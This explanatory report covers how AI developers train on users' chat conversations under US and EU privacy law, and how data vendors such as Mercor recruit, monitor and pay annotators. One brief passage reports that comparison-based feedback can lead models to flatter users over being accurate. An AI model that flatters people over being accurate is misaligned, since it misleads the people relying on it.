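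Users who opt out of training lose more features with some products than with others. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their chat history, and Copilot users can also keep personalised answers. Google combines training and history in one Gemini setting. According to the May 2026 version of Google's notice, when a user turns it off, future chats no longer appear in their activity and some connected apps stop working. Gemini users who want to be able to find past conversations therefore have a reason to leave training on.

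Consent normally includes the right to withdraw it, but users can mostly do so only for future conversations. At OpenAI and Microsoft, opting out applies to new conversations. At Anthropic, turning the setting off also keeps earlier chats out of later training, but the company warns that the data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models it has already trained. If reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, because the chat has been disconnected from the account to protect the user's identity.

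Removing a chat from a finished model is far harder than deleting a file, because training spreads each example's effect over billions of adjustable numbers, mixed with the effects of every other example. King and colleagues consider it practically impossible to isolate the influence of any one piece of training data, and note that language models sometimes reproduce personal information they were trained on. Microsoft says that its models learn general relationships instead of memorising particular conversations, and that it tests and filters for copied material. The risk that a chat will be reproduced probably also depends on how it is used in training, which users can't tell. A chatbot trained to imitate a chat learns directly from its text, whereas a chat used only to train a reward model affects the chatbot through the scores that model gives.

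People named in other people's chats have no say in whether those chats are used for training. Someone who asks for help in a dispute with a landlord will describe the landlord, who may have no account and no way to opt out. The main protection for such people is de-identification. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data before training, and in May 2025 it was the only one of the six developers whose policies described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats. Anthropic has since said that it filters or obscures sensitive data, and OpenAI has said that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets.

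Removing names offers limited protection, because other details in a conversation can identify a person. The landlord of the only bakery in a village, for example, is identifiable without a name. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed Meta AI chats said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

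Children can't legally consent for themselves, and companies differ in how they treat them. Microsoft doesn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18. According to the Stanford study, Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they had opted in, and Anthropic accepted no users under 18, though it did not check ages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts but described no separate training rule for them, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account control whether it trains on their teenager's chats.

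### The developers' case

Developers argue that training on users' chats improves the product for those users. OpenAI says that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate and safer. Microsoft says that a wider range of conversations helps Copilot understand regional languages and local references. If only volunteers contributed, the training data might over-represent enthusiasts, a selection bias that already affects hearts and Arena votes.

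Anthropic also argues that, for safety, it needs examples of scams and abuse to detect them, and examples of harmless chats to avoid flagging those by mistake. People running scams are unlikely to volunteer their conversations, so this is a good argument for using some chats without asking. But Anthropic's terms already let it use flagged chats for this whatever the training setting, so it doesn't need a default of "on" for that purpose.

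The WildChat experiments and Cursor's retraining on live use provide real but modest evidence for the general benefit. Companies with far more data may do better. But a benefit from training on chats doesn't show that the setting has to be on by default. Anthropic built its Claude models under an opt-in rule until the autumn of 2025, and they competed with OpenAI's and Google's. King and colleagues also point to Apple, which does not train its models on users' data.

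Critics disagree about the remedy. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in for training, and developers to filter personal information out of chats by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, accepts in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that more data tends to make these tools more accurate and useful. It argues for a milder rule, that people should always be able to opt out. In May 2025, Meta did not clearly offer its US users a way to do so.

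### US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, though Congress has considered several, most recently in 2024. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which King and colleagues regard as the broadest of the state laws, lets residents see, correct and delete their personal information, limit the use of sensitive details, and stop a company from selling or sharing their data. The law doesn't prohibit a company from collecting chats, and a company that trains its own model on them doesn't have to sell them.

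The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require businesses to disclose their data practices and to follow what they disclose. This gives companies a reason to write permissive policies, since a company that reserves the right to train on everything is less likely to violate its own policy.

King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC imposed a severe remedy, making companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it. One involved the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, which had illegally collected children's health information, and another involved facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops. None of the three cases involved a large developer of language models. A regulator might be reluctant to order the deletion of a leading chatbot's model over some unlawful chats, because the model would be far more expensive than the algorithms deleted in those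 cases.

California's Training Data Transparency Act, which applies from 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their training data. King and colleagues expect little from it, because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. A summary might state that a company trains on user chats, which its help pages already disclose, but not how the company selects or cleans them.

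### European law and the right to object

In the European Union, consent is one of several legal grounds on which a company can use personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows processing that is necessary for a contract or for a "legitimate interest", and developers generally rely on legitimate interest for training. In the Stanford study, every company whose policies mentioned the GDPR claimed this ground.

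Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, supervises many of the large technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) sets out the legitimate interest test. A company has to identify a legitimate interest, consider whether the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people affected, with particular care if they are children.

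In its notice, Google cites its contract with the user as the legal ground for answering a question, and legitimate interest as the ground for using the same exchange to improve its models. It therefore doesn't claim that European users have consented to training on their ordinary text chats, though it does ask for consent to use recordings of their voices to improve its services.

Wheeler reports that Anthropic's revised policy invokes a legitimate interest, namely ensuring that AI has a positive effect on society as it becomes more capable. The Decoder argued that the design of Anthropic's pop-up clearly failed European standards because a box ticked in advance doesn't count as valid consent, which would be a strong objection if Anthropic relied on consent. A company that relies on a legitimate interest doesn't need valid consent, but it still has to be open about what it is doing and pass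 the balancing test. An interest this broad is also difficult to weigh against one person's privacy.

When a company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent to process people's data, they have a right to object. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Google takes objections through its help centre. In practice this looks much like an opt-out default, except that a regulator can ask the company to justify the processing.

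Until recently, it was unclear how the test applies to AI. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, for an opinion. The board issued it that December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EDPB aims to give clarity on personal data and AI* (2024), the opinion covers whether and how developers can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if a developer used personal data unlawfully to build a model. It also considers when a model counts as anonymous, which matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The board left national authorities to decide that question case by case. Its criteria are general, so no developer can cite the opinion as approval of its own training.

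Meta's plan to train generative models in the EU was an early test of the opinion. Meta revised the plan after the opinion and submitted new documents to the Irish regulator, with training due to begin on 27 May 2025. According to Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025), the regulator's recommendations led Meta to rewrite its notices to users, give them more warning and make its objection form easier to use. The regulator did not require Meta to replace the opt-out with an opt-in.

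The Data Protection Commission took a firmer line on private messages in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026. AI agents carry out tasks for a user and may have access to their email or direct messages. Several companies, which the regulator did not name, had planned to train models on data that such tools extracted from private messages. After what the regulator called extensive engagement, they committed not to. The regulator considers that training on private communications seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It gave particular weight to the other people in a conversation, who probably don't know that an agent is reading it.

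The position is less settled for health records and other data that the GDPR specially protects. The regulator said that companies may not train on such data unless they comply fully with the law. It said several had promised not to use it, but its discussions were continuing. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, and said it would take further action if necessary to uphold the commitments on private messages.

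The statement covers messages that an agent or similar tool collects, and doesn't mention text that users paste in themselves. Without the friend's knowledge, an agent could fetch the dinner invitation from the first section out of the user's inbox, or the user could paste it into a chatbot. The commitments should keep the email out of training if an agent fetches it, but if the user pastes it, it becomes part of an ordinary chat.

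## How paid feedback is produced

Unlike people who press thumbs-down in ChatGPT, the annotators whom data vendors pay to write and grade answers often don't know which company's model they are training. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and *New York* magazine. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. That makes any single account hard to check, but people at different companies described the same practices. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, went through nearly every stage of a paid task.

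### One task from order to delivery

A developer usually orders training data because its model does something badly. If it finds that the model is weak at chemistry, it asks a vendor such as Mercor or Scale AI to find chemists who can produce the data. The vendor estimates how long each task will take and quotes a price. It may know little about the developer's plans, sometimes because the developer isn't yet sure what data it needs.

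The vendor then recruits workers. Katya had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the work. A LinkedIn post offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour led her to Mercor. There she had to turn on her webcam and answer specific questions about her CV from an AI interviewer called Melvin. Automated interviews cost a vendor so little that it has no reason to limit the number of applicants. Katya has applied for dozens of data jobs and got three, which is not unusual.

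A few weeks after the interview, Mercor offered her work if she signed a contract, submitted to a background check and installed monitoring software. Another Mercor worker, Chris, said that this software, called Insightful, tracked his time to the second and, if he stopped typing for a few minutes, prompted him to say whether he was working. Mercor could dock his pay for time that the software classed as unproductive.

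Vendors say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use a chatbot to do the task. They all forbid chatbot use because they are selling human expertise, but they also create some of the temptation. When a vendor cut one retail expert's target from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half, she switched the software off and asked two chatbots for help.

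Katya joined a Slack group of several hundred people who wrote requests that someone might send to a chatbot. They wrote the ideal answer to each request, which the industry calls a "golden output", and then a rubric setting out what made it ideal. Some projects also ask for a "reasoning trace", in which the annotator explains every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. On others, the request has to be a "stumper", one that the developer's current model fails at. This saves the developer from paying for examples its model can already handle, but the annotator may spend hours finding a request that works.

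Developers keep their training rubrics secret, but the public ones in OpenAI's HealthBench show what they look like. One question is about an unresponsive neighbour. According to *Feeding the machine* (2025), a Verge feature Dzieza reported with Hayden Field, an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one.

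Each of Katya's tasks took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Some annotators only grade other people's rubrics, while others use the rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers. Once there is enough material for a batch, the vendor sends it to the developer and usually pauses the project until the developer has seen how the data affects its model.

Katya never learned whose model she was working on. Her managers called the developer "the client", and vendors give projects codenames. Workers who discover a client's identity aren't allowed to tell anyone, even their colleagues, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in general terms, as providing expertise in their field to a top AI lab. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors could ask the researchers who would use their rankings about hard cases, but someone in Katya's position can ask only a manager at the vendor,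 who may not know what the data is for either.

Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

### From comparisons to simulated workplaces

Data work used to require much less skill. In the early 2010s, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Later in the decade, Scale AI's Remotasks platform paid people to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for companies developing self-driving cars. ChatGPT then created demand for people who could compare two answers. As the answers improved, comparing them took more knowledge. Only someone with medical training can reliably judge medical advice, for example. Surge AI, a vendor that recruited more selectively than Scale, paid around $30 an hour.

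By about 2024, developers were running into the limits of comparisons, which can reward flattery over accuracy. Expert judges didn't fully solve this, as the resulting models often sounded more expert but still invented legal cases or picked the wrong cells in a spreadsheet.

Developers could train models in programming and mathematics using verifiable rewards, which depend on whether a program can confirm that the answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 became very good at both with these rewards and a few worked examples. For legal briefs and consultants' reports, developers instead pay lawyers and consultants to describe what a good one contains, in enough detail for a program to score the model's attempts.

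People in the data industry told The Verge that a single training run can use tens or hundreds of thousands of these rubrics. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics take a million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 500 people.

A rubric for a finished document doesn't cover the steps that produced it, which matter when a model works as an agent. Vendors therefore build simulated software, known as reinforcement learning environments, where a model can practise clicking and typing without affecting a real customer's account. Some copy well-known products such as the food-delivery service DoorDash, and others imitate one company's internal systems. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, argues that the scoring has to cover the intermediate steps. Checking only whether an email was sent would miss most of what the model did.

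Mercor asks some teams to invent an entire workplace. Lawyers, bankers or human-resources managers receive email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and act as a team in their own profession. They write a hundred or more documents for an imaginary project, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. One worker described spending several 16-hour days on this. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with golden outputs and rubrics for those tasks.

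Such elaborate exercises target work that models do unexpectedly badly. Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, told The Verge in 2025 that models could solve hard, self-contained coding problems but struggled with more ordinary engineering work, where they misused tools and made obvious mistakes. Newer models do much better at long tasks, but developers still pay for examples of whatever their current models get wrong.

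Older kinds of work haven't disappeared. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, said that demand for them was still growing and that the new forms of training complement them. Katya's second project was to evaluate what looked like real people's conversations with a chatbot. Many of the users were Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Another worker, Ernest, who had been an online tutor until his employer replaced him with a chatbot, slowed recordings to a tenth of their speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped speaking.

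### Who does the work and what vendors offer

Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Demand is greatest for software engineering, followed by finance and consulting, but vendors have also advertised for chefs, police sergeants and experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Journalists are well suited to the work because, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out, editors judge whether a text is clear and accurate as part of their job.

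Many of these people have lost work elsewhere. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who train AI in their spare time, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. Dzieza met a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her work within a year. She blamed AI, and then found that almost all the job advertisements matching her skills were for training it.

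Vendors recruit annotators worldwide. Mercor began by finding overseas engineers for technology companies, and Pareto began by supplying executive assistants based in the Philippines. There is no public count of annotators by country.

Advertised pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. AITraining.jobs, a job board, compiles it from vendors' public listings, which it checks every hour. The table shows the platforms with the lowest and highest median rates for several kinds of work.

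| Kind of work | Lowest median hourly rate | Highest median hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any role in English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |

Some of these gaps arise because the platforms hire in different countries, but they remain large in the board's figures for roles open to US residents. For such roles in red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful or faulty answers), the median was $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery, a rival. In a category that combines law, medicine and finance, the range was $24 to $300. The roles within a category may still differ in difficulty, and a high rate may attract far more applicants than there are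 places.

Individual offers go higher still. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported that rate and mentioned a radiologist who had earned about as much in one hour as another contractor made in a week. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure.

### What workers actually earn

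Workers' earnings depend on how many hours a vendor will pay for as well as on the hourly rate. The best US figures on paid hours come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

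Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone working the median hours at the median wage, three unpaid hours a week reduce effective pay from $15 to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76.

These numbers don't describe the whole industry, because the sample is small and both organisations campaign for workers like these. One of the people they quote rates Google's search results through a contractor, which is a different job from writing legal rubrics for Mercor. The gap between the survey's $15 and the much higher rates on the job board mostly reflects different people doing different work, so it doesn't measure how much vendors exaggerate.

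Dzieza's interviews suggest, though, that workers on better rates lose income in similar ways. Nearly everyone he spoke to said that as a project went on, the vendor asked for more, allowed less time and paid less. Katya's third project was almost identical to her first, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Chris began stopping the clock when a task ran over its target and working on unpaid, because he had seen colleagues disappear after admitting they needed longer. He also stopped it while reading instructions. If someone on $50 an hour stops the clock at three and a half hours on a task that takes eight, they earn about $22 per hour worked.

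In the survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Rushed workers may cut corners, so a developer that saves money this way may get less accurate feedback.

Cancelled projects can cost a worker more than any of this. Eight weeks at 20 hours a week and $50 an hour pays $8,000, but if the vendor ends the project after two weeks, the worker earns only $2,000, even though the hourly rate hasn't changed. In her 2026 essay *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls that she was first drawn in when a woman in a writers' Facebook group commented that Mercor was paying $150 an hour and that it was easy money. In an extract in Longreads (2026), Fowler writes that four platforms hired and fired her on seven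 projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people were labelling Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, although it had told them the work would last until the end of the year. It then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour. The workers said the job was exactly the same. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. One supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit new people in those states, but that anyone already on the project could continue at $16.

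Much of this instability starts with the developers. After a pause, a developer may ask for slightly different data that takes longer to produce. The vendor has then estimated too low, and it cuts pay or hurries the workers. Or the developer may decide it has enough chemistry data and needs biology, or move its order to another vendor. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that vendors promise workers nothing because their clients promise them nothing.

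Vendors choose who bears the risk of gaps between tasks. They could pay people to stand by, as many employers do, and charge developers more. But contractors cost nothing while they wait, so a vendor can keep thousands more than it needs and be sure that someone will take each task as soon as it appears.

### Why people take the work

Some people earn very good pay. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Katya said her first project, which was later cancelled, was like having a real job, and she enjoyed experimenting with the models. A chemist found projects that involved demonstrating poker and singing. Respondents to the union's survey also valued flexible work that was easy to get into, which can matter a great deal to someone who is ill or looking after children.

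Flexible hours suit people with another income much better than people without one. Workers have little of the advertised freedom to choose their hours if all the tasks go to whoever responds first. A lawyer with a practice can ignore a message at seven in the evening announcing new tasks, but Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, felt that she couldn't. After five weeks of hearing that a project was about to start, she worked through her evenings with her child to get as many hours as possible before the tasks ran out.

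Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job but had signed up for project work that could pause or end at any time. The contracts probably do make this clear, but managers on some projects treated workers more like employees than freelancers, demanding long hours and attendance at meetings and threatening to remove anyone who worked too slowly.

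Many also dislike what the work is for. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. A linguist told Dzieza that his work dwindled as the model improved. For a year he had steady work writing rubrics for questions that stumped the model. By late 2025 he was lucky to finish one a week instead of three or four, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work.

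### Employees or contractors

Vendors generally treat annotators as independent contractors. In the United States, contractors have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Workers have sued, arguing that they are employees.

California's law is the most favourable to these workers. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three conditions: that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. Vendors that monitor people's screens and set their time limits will have trouble proving the first. The second may be harder still, because producing training data is a data vendor's usual business. If the vendor couldn't prove it, even a lawyer with a thriving practice would count as an employee.

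Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in December 2024. He alleged that its software took regular screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and that it moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to settle for $12.5 million. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, the settlement covers everyone who did this work for Scale while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval but has yet to make a final decision on whether the terms are fair.

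King & Siegel, an employment law firm that represents workers, sees the settlement as a sign of how hard it is for such companies to pass the ABC test. That seems right, but Scale admitted no liability, and no judge decided whether its annotators were employees. Other vendors can keep using contractors and treat occasional settlements as a cost of business.

By March 2026, workers had also sued Surge AI and brought three class actions against Mercor within six months. One of the Mercor complaints, filed in December, describes a man who accepted a project and then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He risked losing access to the platform if he quit the project.

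A further case began in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026. Mercor is accused of wrongly classifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The following month, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private process in which workers usually have to bring their claims one by one. If the judge agrees, the court may never decide whether these people are employees.

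The European Union has legislated on platform workers' employment status instead of leaving it to individual lawsuits. Its Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law still decides what counts as control, so the same annotator could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another.

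The directive's definition of a platform includes companies that organise online work with automated monitoring or decision-making, which seems to fit many data vendors. Some of its protections also apply to people who really are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform has to give reasons. On Data Annotation Tech, Surge's platform, workers often learn that they have lost their jobs only when they log in and see an empty list of tasks, which they call "the dash of death". Dismissing workers this way should now be illegal in the EU. But the directive sets no minimum wage, and it covers only work done inside the EU, so it doesn't help an annotator in Nairobi or Manila.

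### Organising under a confidentiality agreement

Annotators have little bargaining power on their own, and the way vendors organise the work makes it hard for them to act together. They work from home under codenames, competing for the same tasks. Because they aren't allowed to describe past work, they can't easily use one project to get a better rate on the next. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence helps AI developers keep prices down and stops workers from unionising.

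When Mercor moved its Meta workers to the $16 project, it stopped them from messaging one another and removed most of the Slack channels, including those for help and casual conversation. Workers complained on Mercor's official Reddit forum, but the company's moderators quickly deleted their posts, so the workers set up two forums of their own. The EU directive requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, which would rule out this kind of isolation in Europe.

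AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise without fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Dzieza that workers may need something like a union that owns their data collectively, so that companies can't play them off against each other. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor and other vendors, explained that this would be hard because a data vendor whose workers organise can recruit in another country for less, whereas Uber needs drivers where its passengers are.

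The union claims in its report that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The survey covered only US workers, so the comparison depends on other people's research. Some of that research is about content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social networks. Their job is related and often outsourced in a similar way, but their experiences don't show what an annotator in Kenya earns.

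In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used the GDPR to investigate the moderators' work. They argue that companies have long hidden industrial labour inside supply chains, which makes workers' conditions less secure but also leads workers to make collective demands. Data protection law can help these workers because it gives people a right to see the personal data a company holds about them. Without the logs that determine their pay and ratings, workers can hardly show that a vendor treated them unfairly.

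Activists in Europe are trying a similar approach with annotators. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, one of its platforms for annotators. Hetzscholdt's newsletter post *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, which includes an AI-written summary of the case, lists the main allegations as extensive tracking by third parties, invasive biometric checks and failure to give workers their data on request. According to the post, the evidence on tracking and unanswered requests is strong, but the claims about biometrics need more investigation.

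### The Mercor breach

A vendor that interviews people on camera, checks their backgrounds and monitors their computers collects a lot of personal information. Hackers broke into Mercor's store of this information in late March 2026.

They got in through LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in it that collected passwords and other credentials. Security researchers found and removed the code within hours, but LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. The company said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had brought in outside investigators.

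Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. When Nolan reported this on 2 April, Mercor had not answered questions about the gang's claims. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor acknowledged in a later notice that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data.

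Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in one Californian federal court that month. By 22 April the total had reached at least seven, according to Bindley (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal*. The breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to an estimate in one complaint. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* says that the exposed information may include names and Social Security numbers. The plaintiffs in the case it covers also allege that Mercor didn't restrict access to sensitive data, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly.

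Hausfeld, the law firm behind another of the suits, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the platform held recorded interviews and facial biometric data. These remain allegations, and the number of people affected is the plaintiffs' estimate. But the potential harm is greater than in a password leak, because people can't change their faces. It may also extend to people who never earned anything from Mercor, since applicants have to record the interview before they know whether there is work for them.

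## Where the money goes

The hackers broke into Mercor during its best half-year for revenue. The Information, a technology news site that saw the company's financial documents, reports that Mercor took in $614 million between January and June 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

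### What Mercor keeps

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a news story. That comes to about $409 million for the first half of 2026. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter. At that rate, it would have kept about $203 million of the half-year's revenue after those costs, but the true amount is probably a little lower because the margin for 2025 was only 27%.

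茄子 misstates the 70% as growth compared with the first half of 2025. The Information and Sacra both compare the half-year with all of 2025. 茄子's version would put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $361 million, but Sacra estimates that at the end of 2024 Mercor was earning at a rate of only $34.6 million a year.

The $614 million is gross revenue, meaning everything customers paid. When an AI developer pays $75 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer gets $50, for example, Mercor's gross revenue is $75, but it keeps only $25. If Mercor counted only its share as revenue, as an estate agent counts only the commission on a house, its half-year total would be closer to $200 million. Its cut has hardly changed since it was a recruitment business. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, says that Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a developer and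 that Mercor kept roughly 30%.

Mercor has to pay for its own employees, offices and AI use out of the remaining third, so not all of it is profit. Its chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work*, published in August 2026, gives a later and seemingly much higher figure for contractors' pay, saying that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, but it isn't a daily wage, because roughly 30,000 people work on the platform in a week and many of them don't work every day. Over seven days, the average is about $933 a person, or about 19 hours' work at $50 an hour.

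The first-half figures imply an average of only $2.3 million a day, and growth explains most of the difference from the August figure. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's statement that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a year. Two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, close to the August figure, so the claim that contractors get two-thirds fits what Mercor says it pays them.

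In November 2026 investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, double its valuation of October 2025. That is about 49 times the $409 million it paid all its contractors in the first half of the year. The payments are money people have already received, whereas the valuation is extrapolated from the price investors paid for a small part of the company and depends on the profits they expect in later years. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion by the end of October. The valuation is less than seven times that revenue, and about 20 times the third of it that Mercor keeps.

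Some of the investors' $750 million went to employees who sold their shares, though Riley notes that Mercor hasn't disclosed how much. Annotators are contractors, so they were presumably not among the sellers. Some of Mercor's earlier spending may also have benefited its chief executive, Foody. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software for training agents, and that Foody had been an early personal investor in it.

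Mercor told investors that its gross margin would reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If it does, contractors can receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, compared with about 67 cents now. Their total pay could still rise if revenue grows enough. Mercor could also reach that margin without cutting anyone's hourly rate, by selling the same simulated workplace or set of rubrics to several customers and paying the people who wrote them only once.

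### Few vendors and fewer customers

Mercor publishes more about its finances than most of its rivals. The table gives the latest figures for the main vendors. Sacra estimated Mercor's revenue, and The Information reported Handshake's. The other figures come from Contrary Research, which relies on press reports for much of its information about private companies.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Latest valuation |
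|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised, October 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | $24 billion, September 2025 (*Forbes* estimate) |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised, 2026 | $3.5 billion, January 2022 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | $29 billion, June 2025 |
| micro1 | $500 million | Annualised, August 2026 | $500 million, September 2025 |
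| Turing | About $300 million | Annualised, undated | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Annualised revenue overstates what a growing company earned over the year. Mercor was earning at a rate of $760 million a year at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimate, but took in less than half of that during the year. Surge has published nothing since its 2024 figure, so nobody outside the company can say whether Mercor has overtaken it. Handshake's valuation dates from when it was a job site for students, before it entered the AI business in 2025. Its revenue from training AI rose from between $5 million and $10 million a year to nearly $1 billion in about twelve months.

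This business is evidently easy to enter. A company needs a large list of qualified people and one or two large customers, and micro1 reached its present size after raising only $41.6 million. Surge raised no outside money. Its founder, Edwin Chen, started it with his savings and still owns about 75%, a stake that Contrary Research values at $18 billion. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. In 2024 it had about 250 staff and revenue of $1.2 billion. It doesn't disclose what share of its revenue goes to annotators, so the Mercor calculation can't be repeated for it.

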